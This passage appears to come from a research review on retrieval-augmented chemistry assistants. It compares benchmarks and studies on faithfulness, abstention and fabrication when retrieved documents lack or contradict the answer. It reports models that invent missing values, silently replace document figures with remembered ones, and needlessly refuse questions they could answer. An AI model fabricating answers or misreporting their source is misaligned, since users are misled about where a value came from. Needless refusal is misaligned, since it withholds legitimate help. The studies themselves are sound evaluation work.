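ChemBench4K is a different test from LamaLab's ChemBench. Zhong and colleagues report an average relative gain of 17.4 per cent, or about five points. Nearly three-quarters of that gain comes from Mol-Instructions, where answers earn partial credit for resembling the expected one. In one task, the model reads a description and writes the SMILES string of a matching molecule. With retrieval, GPT-4o wrote exactly the expected molecule in 14 of 100 cases, up from 1, and a valid but different molecule in 82, which still earned credit for structural similarity. Partial credit is reasonable for design tasks, since a description can fit several molecules, but an assistant that confused 2-methyltetrahydrofuran with THF would also earn it.

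Part of the gain may come from better formatting. When asked to predict a reaction's product, GPT-3.5 wrote a valid SMILES string in 57 of 100 cases without documents and 96 with them. Retrieved passages full of SMILES strings can show a model how to write one, even if they contain nothing about the reaction.

A second experiment supports this suspicion. Zhong and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with each of six sources and with all six together, using each retrieval method. On ChemBench4K, GPT-3.5 scored 30.5 without documents and at least 36 with all 35 combinations of sources and retrieval method. Even PubMed's biomedical abstracts raised the score to between 37 and 40, although they seem unlikely to help much with predicting solvents or reaction yields. Around six points of the gain may therefore have little to do with the evidence in the documents. The prompts also differed, since only the one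 without documents told the model to answer "directly".

The scores for o1 on ChemBench4K are also hard to interpret. Without documents, it got 5 of 100 questions right when choosing the starting materials for a product, and 6 of 100 when matching descriptions to molecules. Blind guessing would get about 25, so many replies probably contained no option the grader could read, either because of formatting or because o1 declined to choose. With retrieval, the scores rose to 50 and 27. The documents may have supplied evidence or just made o1 more willing to choose an option.

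The task closest to a request for a flash point is property prediction, in which the model must give a number within 5 per cent of the reference value. Retrieval lowered GPT-3.5's score on this task from 18 to 1 and GPT-4o's from 2 to 0. The models may have copied numbers from similar molecules. They may also have found no value in the passages and reported that it was missing, as a faithful assistant should. Both replies score zero, so either could explain the drop.

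#### Two models that gained nothing on MMLU-Chem

With retrieval, GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Chem fell from 74.6 to 73.9 per cent, a difference of two questions, and o1's fell from 85.8 to 85.5 per cent, a difference of one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the material, because MMLU is a common test and training data cover related knowledge.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how the models used the documents. They may have used passages that agreed with their training, or ignored the passages and answered from memory. Ignoring the passages would be unfaithful, since the prompt required answers from the documents. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to label which contexts were sufficient to answer the question. If the search had found the answer to only half of the questions, for example, at least 35 per cent of o1's answers would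 have been right without support from the documents.

Given the flat scores, o1 declined at most 14.5 per cent of the MMLU-Chem questions. If the search failed more often than that, o1 must have answered some questions without sufficient context.

#### Why ChemLLM got worse

With retrieval, the average score of ChemLLM, a small model trained for chemistry, fell from 21.90 to 19.14. It improved on MMLU-Chem, from 37.6 to 43.2, but got worse on the other three sets. The detailed scores suggest a more basic failure than being misled by irrelevant documents. When ChemLLM had to describe a molecule in words, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 34 to 0. Even a wrong description would normally share words such as "the" and "molecule" with the reference, so a zero suggests that the model wrote nothing usable. On multiple-choice questions about reaction temperature,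 its score fell from 21 to 4, far below chance. ChemLLM probably could not handle the longer prompt. If so, its decline is weak evidence about whether it relied on the documents.

#### Passages that the search ranked too low

The same experiments show that a larger collection can produce worse context. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7 on Mol-Instructions with patents alone and fused rankings, but 45.8 with the full collection, which includes the same patents. The patents make up only 143,000 of about 101 million snippets, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the search ranked the helpful snippets too low.

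They say chemistry is hard to search because each compound has many names and notations, and because similarity of meaning is a poor guide for some tasks. To predict a reaction's yield, for instance, a chemist might want reactions of the same type, while the search returns reactions with the same compounds. As the number of retrieved passages increased from 1 to 15, scores on MMLU-Chem and ChemBench4K first rose and then fell.

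#### No permission to decline

Under the prompts in the paper's appendix, the model must answer "based on the given document" and output only the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it must also choose from the given options. None of the prompts includes instructions for when the document lacks the answer, and the model can't even note that the passages concern a different compound, because it may output nothing else. A model that invented an answer was therefore doing roughly what the prompt required. The benchmark measures whether retrieval helps models that have to answer, and a laboratory that allows its assistant to decline could see quite different behaviour.

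### The LLM Playground

Exler and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built the LLM Playground to compare ways of turning a language model into a scientific assistant. They published it in April 2026 but used older models: Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, and three sizes of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. They scored every version on ChemBench, whose published code gives no credit for a blank answer.

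In the simplest design with retrieval, the model first writes search queries for arXiv, a preprint server, and lists any SMILES strings for a tool to convert into names. It then answers from the results. A second design, RAG-Reasoning, adds a step in which the model reasons about the results before it answers. Two designs use no documents. In the Reasoning design, the model drafts an explanation and criticises it five times. In the Ensemble design, a small model writes several lines of thought and a large one judges them. The fifth design adds search to the Ensemble.

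The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Reasoning, no documents | RAG-Reasoning | Ensemble, no documents | Ensemble with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 73.1 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 71.4 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 41.5 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 39.5 |

Llama did best with RAG-Reasoning and nearly as well with simple retrieval, at 64.6. Every size of R1 did best without documents. Exler and colleagues did not run R1 with simple retrieval, because it always reasons before it answers.

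The paper attributes Llama's result to its writing good queries and following the instruction to use the supplied data, even when its own knowledge points to a different answer. That would make Llama the more faithful model, but the paper supports this explanation only with benchmark scores. A direct test would use questions on which the documents and the model's memory disagree, and count how often the model followed each.

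The scores are also less clear than this explanation suggests. Search lowered Llama's score by more than two points in the Ensemble design. Most of Llama's gain over the unmodified model comes from one category, analytical chemistry, where RAG-Reasoning raised the score from about 41 to 71. The Reasoning design reached 63 in that category without any documents, which means much of that gain did not depend on retrieval.

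The paper also overstates R1's lead. It reports average improvements over unmodified Llama of 120 per cent for the 32B model and 122 per cent for the 70B model. It also describes Llama's 65.0 as an 8 per cent improvement, which puts the starting score at about 60. R1's best scores of 72.0 and 73.1 are therefore roughly 20 per cent higher. The 120 and 122 per cent figures probably give the new score as a percentage of the old one.

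#### Three explanations for DeepSeek R1

Exler and colleagues offer three possible reasons why documents did not help R1. The model may have written poor search queries, it may not have used the passages it received, or the tools may have returned poor material. The third reason is plausible because arXiv is strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science, and many chemists post preprints elsewhere.

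If the queries or the tools were at fault, R1 often lacked enough context and should have reported that. If R1 ignored good passages, it failed to stay with its documents. The results don't show which happened because, as Exler and colleagues acknowledge, they had no clear way to measure how relevant the retrieved text was to each question.

Swapping the retrieved passages between R1 and Llama could help explain why R1 scored lower with retrieval. R1 would answer from the passages found with Llama's queries, and Llama from those found with R1's. If R1's score rose, its own queries were probably the problem. If chemists judged the passages relevant and R1 still did no better, it was probably not using them. The designs would also need to match more closely, because RAG-Reasoning leaves out the repeated self-criticism of the Reasoning design. That omission, rather than the documents, could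 have caused R1's loss of three points or more.

The prompts leave it mostly unclear what the models should have done. The final prompt in simple retrieval includes instructions not to "create new results" and to rely on the earlier messages, which is close to an instruction to be faithful. The RAG-Reasoning prompt describes the model as a chemistry student with knowledge of core chemistry and includes an instruction to "identify knowledge gaps" if it is uncertain, but it also calls for a final answer. A model could therefore note that the search had found nothing useful and still have to choose an option. None of the prompts includes an explicit option to decline.

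Toxicity and safety questions were an exception to the general pattern. All four models, including the three sizes of R1, scored highest on them with RAG-Reasoning. The scores were low, at 45 or less, and the margins over the next-best design were below two points, but the results show no sign that retrieval harms answers about safety.

### LabSafety Bench and "contextual distraction"

A larger study of safety questions found the opposite. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) tested 19 models on laboratory safety in chemistry, biology and physics. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios in which models list the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the text-only questions, at 86.6 per cent. No model reached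 70 per cent on the hazard lists.

To test retrieval, Zhou and colleagues indexed safety guidance from bodies such as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the World Health Organization. For each question, the program placed the two chunks most similar to it, each cut to 500 tokens, before the prompt. Most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, became less accurate on both the multiple-choice questions and the scenarios. A few open models improved on individual tasks, but none improved consistently. The paper's text describes the decline as "notable" but doesn't give its size.

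Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause is "contextual distraction", in which general guidance, although true, draws the model's attention away from details of the question. This could happen with their question about the first step to take after a large spill of dry ice in an enclosed laboratory. The right answer is to evacuate, because the carbon dioxide gas can suffocate people. One wrong option is to clean up with a mask and gloves. A passage on dry ice may well recommend gloves, since the solid causes frostbite, and this advice could make the wrong option look better.

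#### Evidence for distraction

The best support comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-4o wrote short safety notes as hints. It was given the topic of each question, such as "fume hood", but not the question. The notes averaged 139 tokens. They raised the accuracy of Vicuna-13B, a weak open model, by as much as 23 points, but had little effect on the stronger commercial models or lowered their accuracy. Because the notes were on topic by design, a failed search cannot explain these results, so relevant text can do some harm even when the search works.

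The hints are only partly comparable to retrieved guidance, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have made mistakes. The published examples also do not show that hints distract models. In one, Vicuna-13B was given a hint, reasoned from frostbite to gloves, and chose to clean up the dry ice, but it had made the same choice without the hint.

#### Other explanations

Poor retrieval could produce the same decline. Zhou and colleagues also found that the ChemCrow assistant slightly lowered accuracy on the text-only questions, which they attribute to searches that sometimes missed relevant information, since short questions can involve several separate facts. Their own search, which returned only two chunks, could have the same problem. They do not report how often those chunks contained the information needed to answer the question.

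The collection should have covered most of the questions, because experts drew the questions' key points from the same guidance. But GPT-4o was also instructed to add related facts from an online search when drafting the questions, so some answers may not be in the collection.

Grading could also explain part of the decline. On multiple-choice questions, a reply that does not clearly select one option counts as wrong, even if the model honestly says that the guidance does not cover the question. Zhou and colleagues also observed that smaller models, such as Vicuna-7B, often followed instructions less well with the extra text, which would produce more replies without a clear choice.

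In the scenarios, a judge measures the share of reference hazards that appear in the model's list. This favors longer lists, and invented hazards don't lower the score. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o until Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, which put GPT-4o ahead. Retrieval could lower the score just by making the lists shorter or narrower.

Some models may instead have scored worse because they were faithful to their documents. A model that confined itself to two general passages would leave out hazards specific to the scenario. The context would fully support its list, but the list would miss much of the reference answer. That would be a bad result for a chemist who wants to know every danger, though a success in a study of whether assistants stay with their documents. The accuracy score cannot distinguish this faithfulness from distraction.

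An evaluator could separate these explanations by running each question with three kinds of context: the passage experts drew it from, the ordinary search results, and an unrelated passage of the same length. If accuracy fell even with the source passage, distraction would be the likely cause. If it fell only with the search results, the problem would be the search. A similar fall with all three would suggest that the prompt's length or format was the cause. Gold context nearly doubled accuracy on ChemComp, but the answers to those questions are facts stated in the passages, while many safety questions require the model to judge which of several true precautions matters most.

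*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study from the University of Virginia, proposes that the assistant answer before retrieving documents, then explicitly reconcile its answer with them. This protects the first answer from distraction and makes disagreements visible. But the first answer comes from parametric knowledge, so the method relies on the reconciliation step to catch errors. An assistant that recalled −10 °C for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran and then retrieved the THF sheet would have to notice that the sheet neither confirms nor contradicts its figure. The commentary does not test whether models can do this.

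Another objection in the commentary is that the models were out of date by the time the journal published the study. This also applies to the studies by Zhong and colleagues and by Exler and colleagues, since none of the three tested a model newer than early 2025. Newer models may be harder to distract, but they may also be able to answer more of the questions without the documents, and so need them less.

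### HChemSafety and the lack of unanswerable questions

Every question in ChemRAG-Bench and LabSafety Bench has a reference answer, so neither benchmark includes questions designed to be declined. The same is true of HChemSafety, a much larger dataset on hazardous chemicals that *QChunker* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test ways of dividing documents into chunks. The dataset has 35,000 documents, 135,000 question-answer pairs and an evaluation set of 19,000 questions.

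A language model extracted facts from the benchmark's documents and stored them as a network of substances and properties. Software then generated questions from the network. Some require one fact, and others require a chain of facts, a summary of several facts, or a yes-or-no answer. Each answer comes from the network, so the documents should contain it. The benchmark has no category for questions that the documents cannot answer.

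Zhao and colleagues score answers with BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which mainly measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. Abstaining would therefore score worse than giving a wrong value. ROUGE-L, for instance, measures the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. For example, the reference might be "The flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran is −10 °C". An assistant that writes the same sentence with tetrahydrofuran's value of −21.2 °C matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.875. The answer "The retrieved sheet does not cover this compound" matches only the first word and scores 0.125.

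The HChemSafety experiments are relevant to one earlier problem, the chunk that contains a flash point but has lost the compound's name. *QChunker* checks each chunk against the whole document and rewrites it to include missing definitions or background, using only information stated in the document. On HChemSafety, the full method raised the METEOR score from 0.315 with fixed-length chunks to 0.365. Without the rewriting step it still reached 0.361, so most of the gain came from splitting the documents in better places. A wrong number lowers these scores only slightly, so they may understate the value of restoring a compound's name.

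HChemSafety could also supply the unanswerable questions that chemistry tests lack. An evaluator could find substances with no flash point in the network and ask for that value, while the documents still contained many flash points for similar substances. A chemist would again have to check the documents, because the value might be there even if the model failed to extract it.

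## Experiments outside chemistry with insufficient or contradictory context

Most chemistry benchmarks do not establish whether the context contained the answer. Researchers outside chemistry label each context as sufficient or insufficient, delete the answer, or add a document that contradicts the answer. They then count wrong answers and abstentions. Their questions come mainly from encyclopaedias, news and government websites, and most of the models they tested date from 2024.

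### Checking the context before answering

Joren and colleagues developed their definition of sufficient context at Google. Two members of the team, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), describe in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* how they turned it into an automatic check. Experts labelled 115 pairs of a question and a context. A language model then labelled the same pairs "true" or "false" for sufficient context, and the team improved its prompt by adding step-by-step reasoning and one worked example. The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the experts at least 93 per cent of the time. The check is done without the right answer, so a working assistant could run it on a live question.

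One of their example questions is which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and its causes matches the question closely but does not name the laboratory (CERN). The rater should label the passage insufficient, like the THF sheet in the flash-point example.

The team applied the rater to three public sets of questions and had Gemini grade each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. Large models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller open models made mistakes and abstained needlessly even when the context was sufficient. Gemma, Google's open model, answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that the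 extra text makes a model more confident, so it abstains less.

If the 66.1 per cent covers only the questions for which the search failed, those questions may also be harder, which could explain some of that rise. The models also sometimes answered correctly with insufficient context, because a passage can clear up an ambiguity or fill one gap in the model's knowledge.

The team then used the label to decide when an assistant should decline:

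1. The model drafts an answer, and the program estimates the model's confidence in it. It either samples several answers and has the model mark each one correct or incorrect, or, more cheaply, asks once for an answer and the probability that it is right.
2. A smaller rater, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula fitted to earlier questions, converts the confidence and the label into a probability that the draft is wrong.
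4. The assistant declines if that probability is above a threshold. A lower threshold raises selective accuracy and reduces coverage.

With invented weights, the formula in step 3 might be:

P(wrong) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 2 − 3 × confidence − 1.5 × label

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient context. A draft with a confidence of 0.9 then has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient and a 33 per cent chance if it is not. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the assistant would answer when the context is sufficient and decline when it is not. In Google's tests, adding the label raised selective accuracy by up to 10 per cent over confidence alone.

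Like other confidence thresholds, this one can still let through an answer recalled from training. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the same assistant would give the draft in both cases. A developer who wants answers only from the documents should have the assistant decline whenever the context is labelled insufficient, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Irrelevant documents and needless refusals

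In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the LabSafety Bench team) report what looks like the opposite problem, in which irrelevant documents make models refuse questions they could have answered. In their example, a model that knows when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended replies "I don't know" after receiving a passage about a bobsleigh event at the same games.

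The researchers tested two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 7B on Chinese questions and Llama 3.1 8B on English ones. The questions were simple and factual, with short answers. The researchers first asked each question repeatedly without documents to find out which ones the model could usually answer. They then supplied ten passages, either all irrelevant or with one relevant passage among them. The irrelevant passages were hard to dismiss because a search had picked them for their similarity to the question in wording and meaning.

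The table shows what happened to the questions that Qwen could usually answer, calculated from the published rates.

| Context | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant passages | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

Ten irrelevant passages made Qwen fail most of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Slightly more of these failures were refusals than wrong answers. The paper emphasises the refusals, but wrong answers also more than doubled. A single relevant passage reversed nearly all of the loss.

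Much of the apparent conflict with Google's result comes from differences in how the models behaved without documents. Gemma gave few wrong answers without them, so it was probably declining most of the questions it could not answer, and adding text made it attempt them. Without documents, Qwen got 57 per cent of all questions wrong and declined only 2.7 per cent, so its rate of declining could hardly fall. With irrelevant passages, it declined 36 per cent of all questions and got 53 per cent wrong.

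OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved more like Qwen in the *Know Or Not* experiments, in which Foo and colleagues removed the answer to each question from the collection. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o declined 2 per cent of questions when given no context and 40 per cent when given five retrieved entries that lacked the answer. The prompt told it to indicate when it found no relevant information, which may be a clearer instruction when there are documents to search.

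Differences in model, prompt or training could each explain a gap of this size. A stricter prompt raised GPT-4o's abstention rate by about 20 percentage points on the same questions, and different training raised Qwen's from 0 to 72 per cent on the same passages. None of these studies tested Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o with the same prompt and contexts, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes to the gap.

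Zhou, Huang and colleagues call Qwen's refusals needless because the model could have answered from its training. For an assistant that must stay with its documents, however, all of these refusals are correct, and Qwen was wrong to answer the 64 per cent of questions that it did.

Their results are also relevant to Google's use of confidence. They estimated confidence from how often repeated answers agreed, and measured its quality with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Llama scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one passage was relevant. Qwen scored 0.250, 0.261 and 0.078 in the same conditions. Confidence was therefore least reliable when the retrieved passages lacked the answer, which is a good reason to check the context separately.

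### What an instruction to decline changes

The easiest way for developers to encourage abstention is to ask for it in the prompt. Foo and colleagues compared three prompts on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules. The basic prompt asked GPT-4o to cite its sources and to indicate when it found nothing relevant. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context and abstain if the information was unavailable. The third presented the context as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion, a wording earlier researchers had proposed to keep models close to the text.

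The documents did not contain the answer to any of the questions, so GPT-4o should always have declined to answer. The table shows the results with five retrieved entries, converted to shares of all questions.

| Prompt | Declined | Answered, at least partly right | Answered, mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Conservative | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| Narrator's opinion | 38% | 16% | 46% |

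The conservative prompt cut the number of answers, which were mostly wrong, by more than a third, but GPT-4o still answered about four questions in ten. When the prompt contained the whole remaining collection instead of five entries, the model declined less often, 27 per cent of the time with the basic prompt and 49 per cent with the conservative one. The basic prompt already invited the model to report missing information, so a comparison with no such instruction might show a larger effect.

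The experiment cannot show how many answerable questions the conservative prompt would make GPT-4o refuse. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested a related instruction, which told models to answer "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or several answers. On ordinary contexts with no conflict, the instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 per cent. An instruction about missing answers may lower accuracy by more or less than this, but a developer should expect some loss and measure it.

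Detailed instructions do not always stop a model from answering when the answer is missing. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro read Wikipedia pages in batches, starting with the pages the search ranked highest. They told it to quote its evidence and name the page or, if the answer was missing, to explain why each excerpt was insufficient and write "Answer not found in the given context". On batches without a relevant page, Gemini gave a false answer 54.3 per cent of the time. Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages, so a few of these answers may have had support that the dataset does not list.

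The team added up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing a correct "answer not found", and saw no significant improvement. Grill and colleagues had a similar result with examples of completed safety-sheet forms.

A high error rate per batch is a particular problem for assistants that search repeatedly, because each extra round gives the model another chance to answer too early. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that Gemini received an average of 3.8 irrelevant batches before the right one, accuracy fell considerably. If each irrelevant batch carried an independent 54.3 per cent risk of a false answer, the model would get through four batches without error only about 4 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because low-ranked pages are less likely to prompt a false answer.

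### How much the choice of model matters

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rather than comparing prompts. His software filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to write documents from it. Because the database determines what the documents contain, no human or model has to judge whether an answer is missing. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents. Others were about an optional field that a particular document leaves out, just as a safety sheet might omit the flash point.

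Roig uses "grounding" to mean accuracy on facts stated in a single document. The table shows grounding for selected models at a context length of 32,000 tokens, and fabrication rates at three context lengths. Each figure comes from the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) that gave the best result, so ordinary use would probably give somewhat worse results.

| Model | Grounding, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
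|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama made up missing ones nearly fifteen times as often. The two would score about the same on a test with only answerable questions. By contrast, Grill and colleagues found that models tended to be either good at both finding facts and not inventing them or bad at both, but they tested only four models.

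The median model fabricated about 26 per cent of the time at the shortest length. A model's size did not reliably predict its fabrication rate. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40 per cent of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50 per cent with 70 billion and 27 per cent with 405 billion. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training. This fits the differences between model families, but he did not train any models to test it.

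Context length also matters to anyone who plans to paste whole documents into the prompt instead of retrieving passages. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it invented answers to more than two-thirds of the trick questions. Five chunks of 512 tokens, a typical amount for the chemistry systems described earlier, total under 3,000 tokens. The context lengths Roig tested are closer to that of a prompt containing several complete papers.

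### Training models to abstain

Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested two training methods, R-tuning and in-context fine-tuning. In R-tuning, developers find the questions a model gets wrong and train it to answer those with "I don't know". In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training questions. One version used only irrelevant passages and trained the model to give the right answer to questions it could already answer and "I don't know" to the rest. Another mixed relevant and irrelevant passages and trained the model to always give the right answer.

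Each cell in the table gives the percentages of all questions that Qwen answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 57 / 3 | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
| R-tuning | 32 / 49 / 19 | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 40 / 49 / 10 | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
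| In-context, mixed passages | 44 / 56 / 0 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 |

The paper favours in-context training with irrelevant passages because it tripled the number of right answers when no passage helped. R-tuning caused the most needless refusals. When given irrelevant passages, the R-tuned Qwen declined 68 per cent of the questions it could normally answer. But a developer who wants a strict assistant would have reason to prefer R-tuning, which lowered the fabrication rate from 64 to 28 per cent and lost only 7 per cent of the answers when the right passage was present. Training with irrelevant passages left the fabrication rate at 58 per cent and made Qwen decline 23 per cent of the questions that its context did answer.

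That 23 per cent is easy to miss in the paper's overall score, because the score counts a refusal as correct if the model did not know the answer beforehand, even when one of the passages contained it. The team warns that refusal scores in this condition need careful interpretation.

None of these methods trained Qwen to answer only from the documents, as a strict chemistry assistant must. In training, the correct reply was always either the right answer or one that depended on whether the model could answer without the passages. A stricter training set would pair irrelevant passages with "not in the documents" even when the model could answer without them, and include enough relevant passages to keep it from declining every question.

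### Forcing exact quotations

A program can also restrict what the model can write. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed with aircraft maintenance in mind, where a paraphrase of a certified manual may not be acceptable. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. The program then gives zero probability to every token that would not continue an exact, unbroken stretch of the retrieved text. A closing bracket returns the model to free writing.

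Between 98 and 100 per cent of the method's quotations appeared word for word in the context, across three small open models and several datasets. When the models were only told to put quotations in brackets, the share was as low as 37 per cent for one model on medical questions. The constraint slowed answers on long contexts, from about 2 seconds to more than 6 on the medical set.

It did not teach the models to abstain. About a quarter of the 1,420 questions in the aerospace test have no answer in their passage, and the prompt told models to write "No answer" in such cases. Signé and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.88 or more and describe abstention as strong. F1 combines precision and recall, but here it measures how well a system identifies the answerable questions, and a system that answered everything would score 0.86. The published accuracy and recall imply these fabrication rates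 on the unanswerable questions:

| Model | One passage, free quotations | One passage, exact quotations | Five passages, free quotations | Five passages, exact quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral Nemo | 59% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 46% | 50% | 49% |

Exact quotation barely changed the rate for Llama and Qwen but raised it for Mistral. Adding four extra passages raised it for every model, which supports Google's finding that insufficient context encourages wrong answers. Some of the extra passages may have contained an answer, so the increase could be slightly overstated.

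Guaranteeing that quotations are exact does not protect a chemist from a wrong value. In "The flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran is [−21.2 °C]", the value is quoted exactly, but from the sheet for THF, a different compound. Signé and colleagues acknowledge that the model still selects what to extract. The quotation could also omit a minus sign, since "10.0 °C" appears exactly within "−10.0 °C". A program for chemistry would need to extract the product name, property, sign, value and unit together.

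### Contexts that contradict each other or the model

*FaithEval* tests how models handle missing answers and two kinds of contradiction. Ming and colleagues made 2,400 unanswerable questions by taking passages from ten existing datasets and having GPT-4o remove the evidence for the answer while changing as little else as possible. One question is whether more Dallas commuters shared cars or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those figures only for 2015. For 1,500 inconsistent questions, GPT-4o wrote a second version of the passage that supports a different answer, and the model under test received both versions. People checked the questions in both sets.

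The prompts told models to use only the context and to answer "unknown" or "conflict" where appropriate. The table gives the share of correct replies for half of the 18 models, all released by September 2024. Other phrases with the same meaning as "unknown" or "conflict" also count.

| Model | Reported a missing answer | Reported a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 93% |
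| Gemma 2 27B | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49% | 86% |
| Command R+ | 40% | 51% |
| Phi-3 medium | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 14% |

The best models found contradictions much more reliably than missing answers. A contradiction is visible in the text, such as two names for the same tiger or two dates for the same event, whereas a model can only establish that an answer is missing by reading all of the text without finding it. Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step helped, but even then the best score on missing answers was 72 per cent.

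Scores on ordinary passages did not predict these results. Phi-3 medium answered 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, close to the best model's 80 per cent. When the evidence was removed, it wrote the requested word "unknown" only 7 per cent of the time. The 25 per cent in the table also counts looser phrasings.

In the third task, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. GPT-4o wrote passages supporting a false answer to each of about 1,000 school science questions, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the true answer 96.3 per cent of the time. With the false passage and an instruction to use only the context, it gave the passage's answer 47.5 per cent of the time, although people could find that answer in 95 per cent of a sample of the passages.

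Ming and colleagues count the rest as failures of faithfulness, which is correct by their definition, but the same behavior can protect a user. For example, a model would be right to question Sigma-Aldrich's melting point of −20 °C for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. But if it silently replaces the figure with one from memory, the user will believe that the new figure came from the sheet. It would be better to report the printed value and add that it looks wrong. The test gives no credit for that, because each question is multiple choice.

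These scores are for models that are now two years old, but the test is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of large models, includes *FaithEval*'s missing-answer and conflict tasks in its evaluation and relates both to legal work with incomplete or contradictory case files. Roig's results from the end of 2025 suggest that some newer models fabricate far less. However, he used invented facts, which a model cannot recall from training, so his results test only part of the problem.

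### Decline, or answer from memory with a label?

If the documents lack the answer but the model may know it, a developer can make the assistant decline or let it give an answer labelled as coming from memory. The experiments provide arguments for both designs, but none tested labelled answers on real users.

Strict refusal withholds correct answers. Without documents, Qwen correctly answered 78 per cent of the questions it usually knew, and an assistant that always declined would give the user none of those answers. A user who needs the answer will look elsewhere, perhaps by asking the same model without documents.

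The case for declining to answer is that answers from memory can be poor. Foo and colleagues found that when GPT-4o answered despite the conservative prompt, only 33 per cent of its answers were even partly right. Under the earlier scoring rule, which deducts L points for each wrong answer, such answers are worth giving only if L is below about 0.5, compared with 3.6 for the questions Qwen usually answered correctly from memory.

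Web search does not fully solve this. Foo and colleagues also used Gemini with web search to check GPT-4o's answers. Gemini was nearly always right when it marked an answer as false, but it marked 59 per cent of the mostly wrong answers as factual. A label such as "from general knowledge, checked online" could therefore falsely reassure users.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues propose a more selective rule. They sample the model's answers with and without documents and measure how much the answers disagree in each case. If the answers are consistent without documents, the model can rely on its memory. If the documents make the answers much more consistent, they probably contain something useful. Refusal becomes an option only when neither source seems adequate. With ten irrelevant passages, the untrained Qwen's needless refusal rate was 77 per cent under a simple confidence threshold and 28 per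 cent under this rule. The share of questions that it either answered correctly or rightly declined rose from 44 to 52 per cent.

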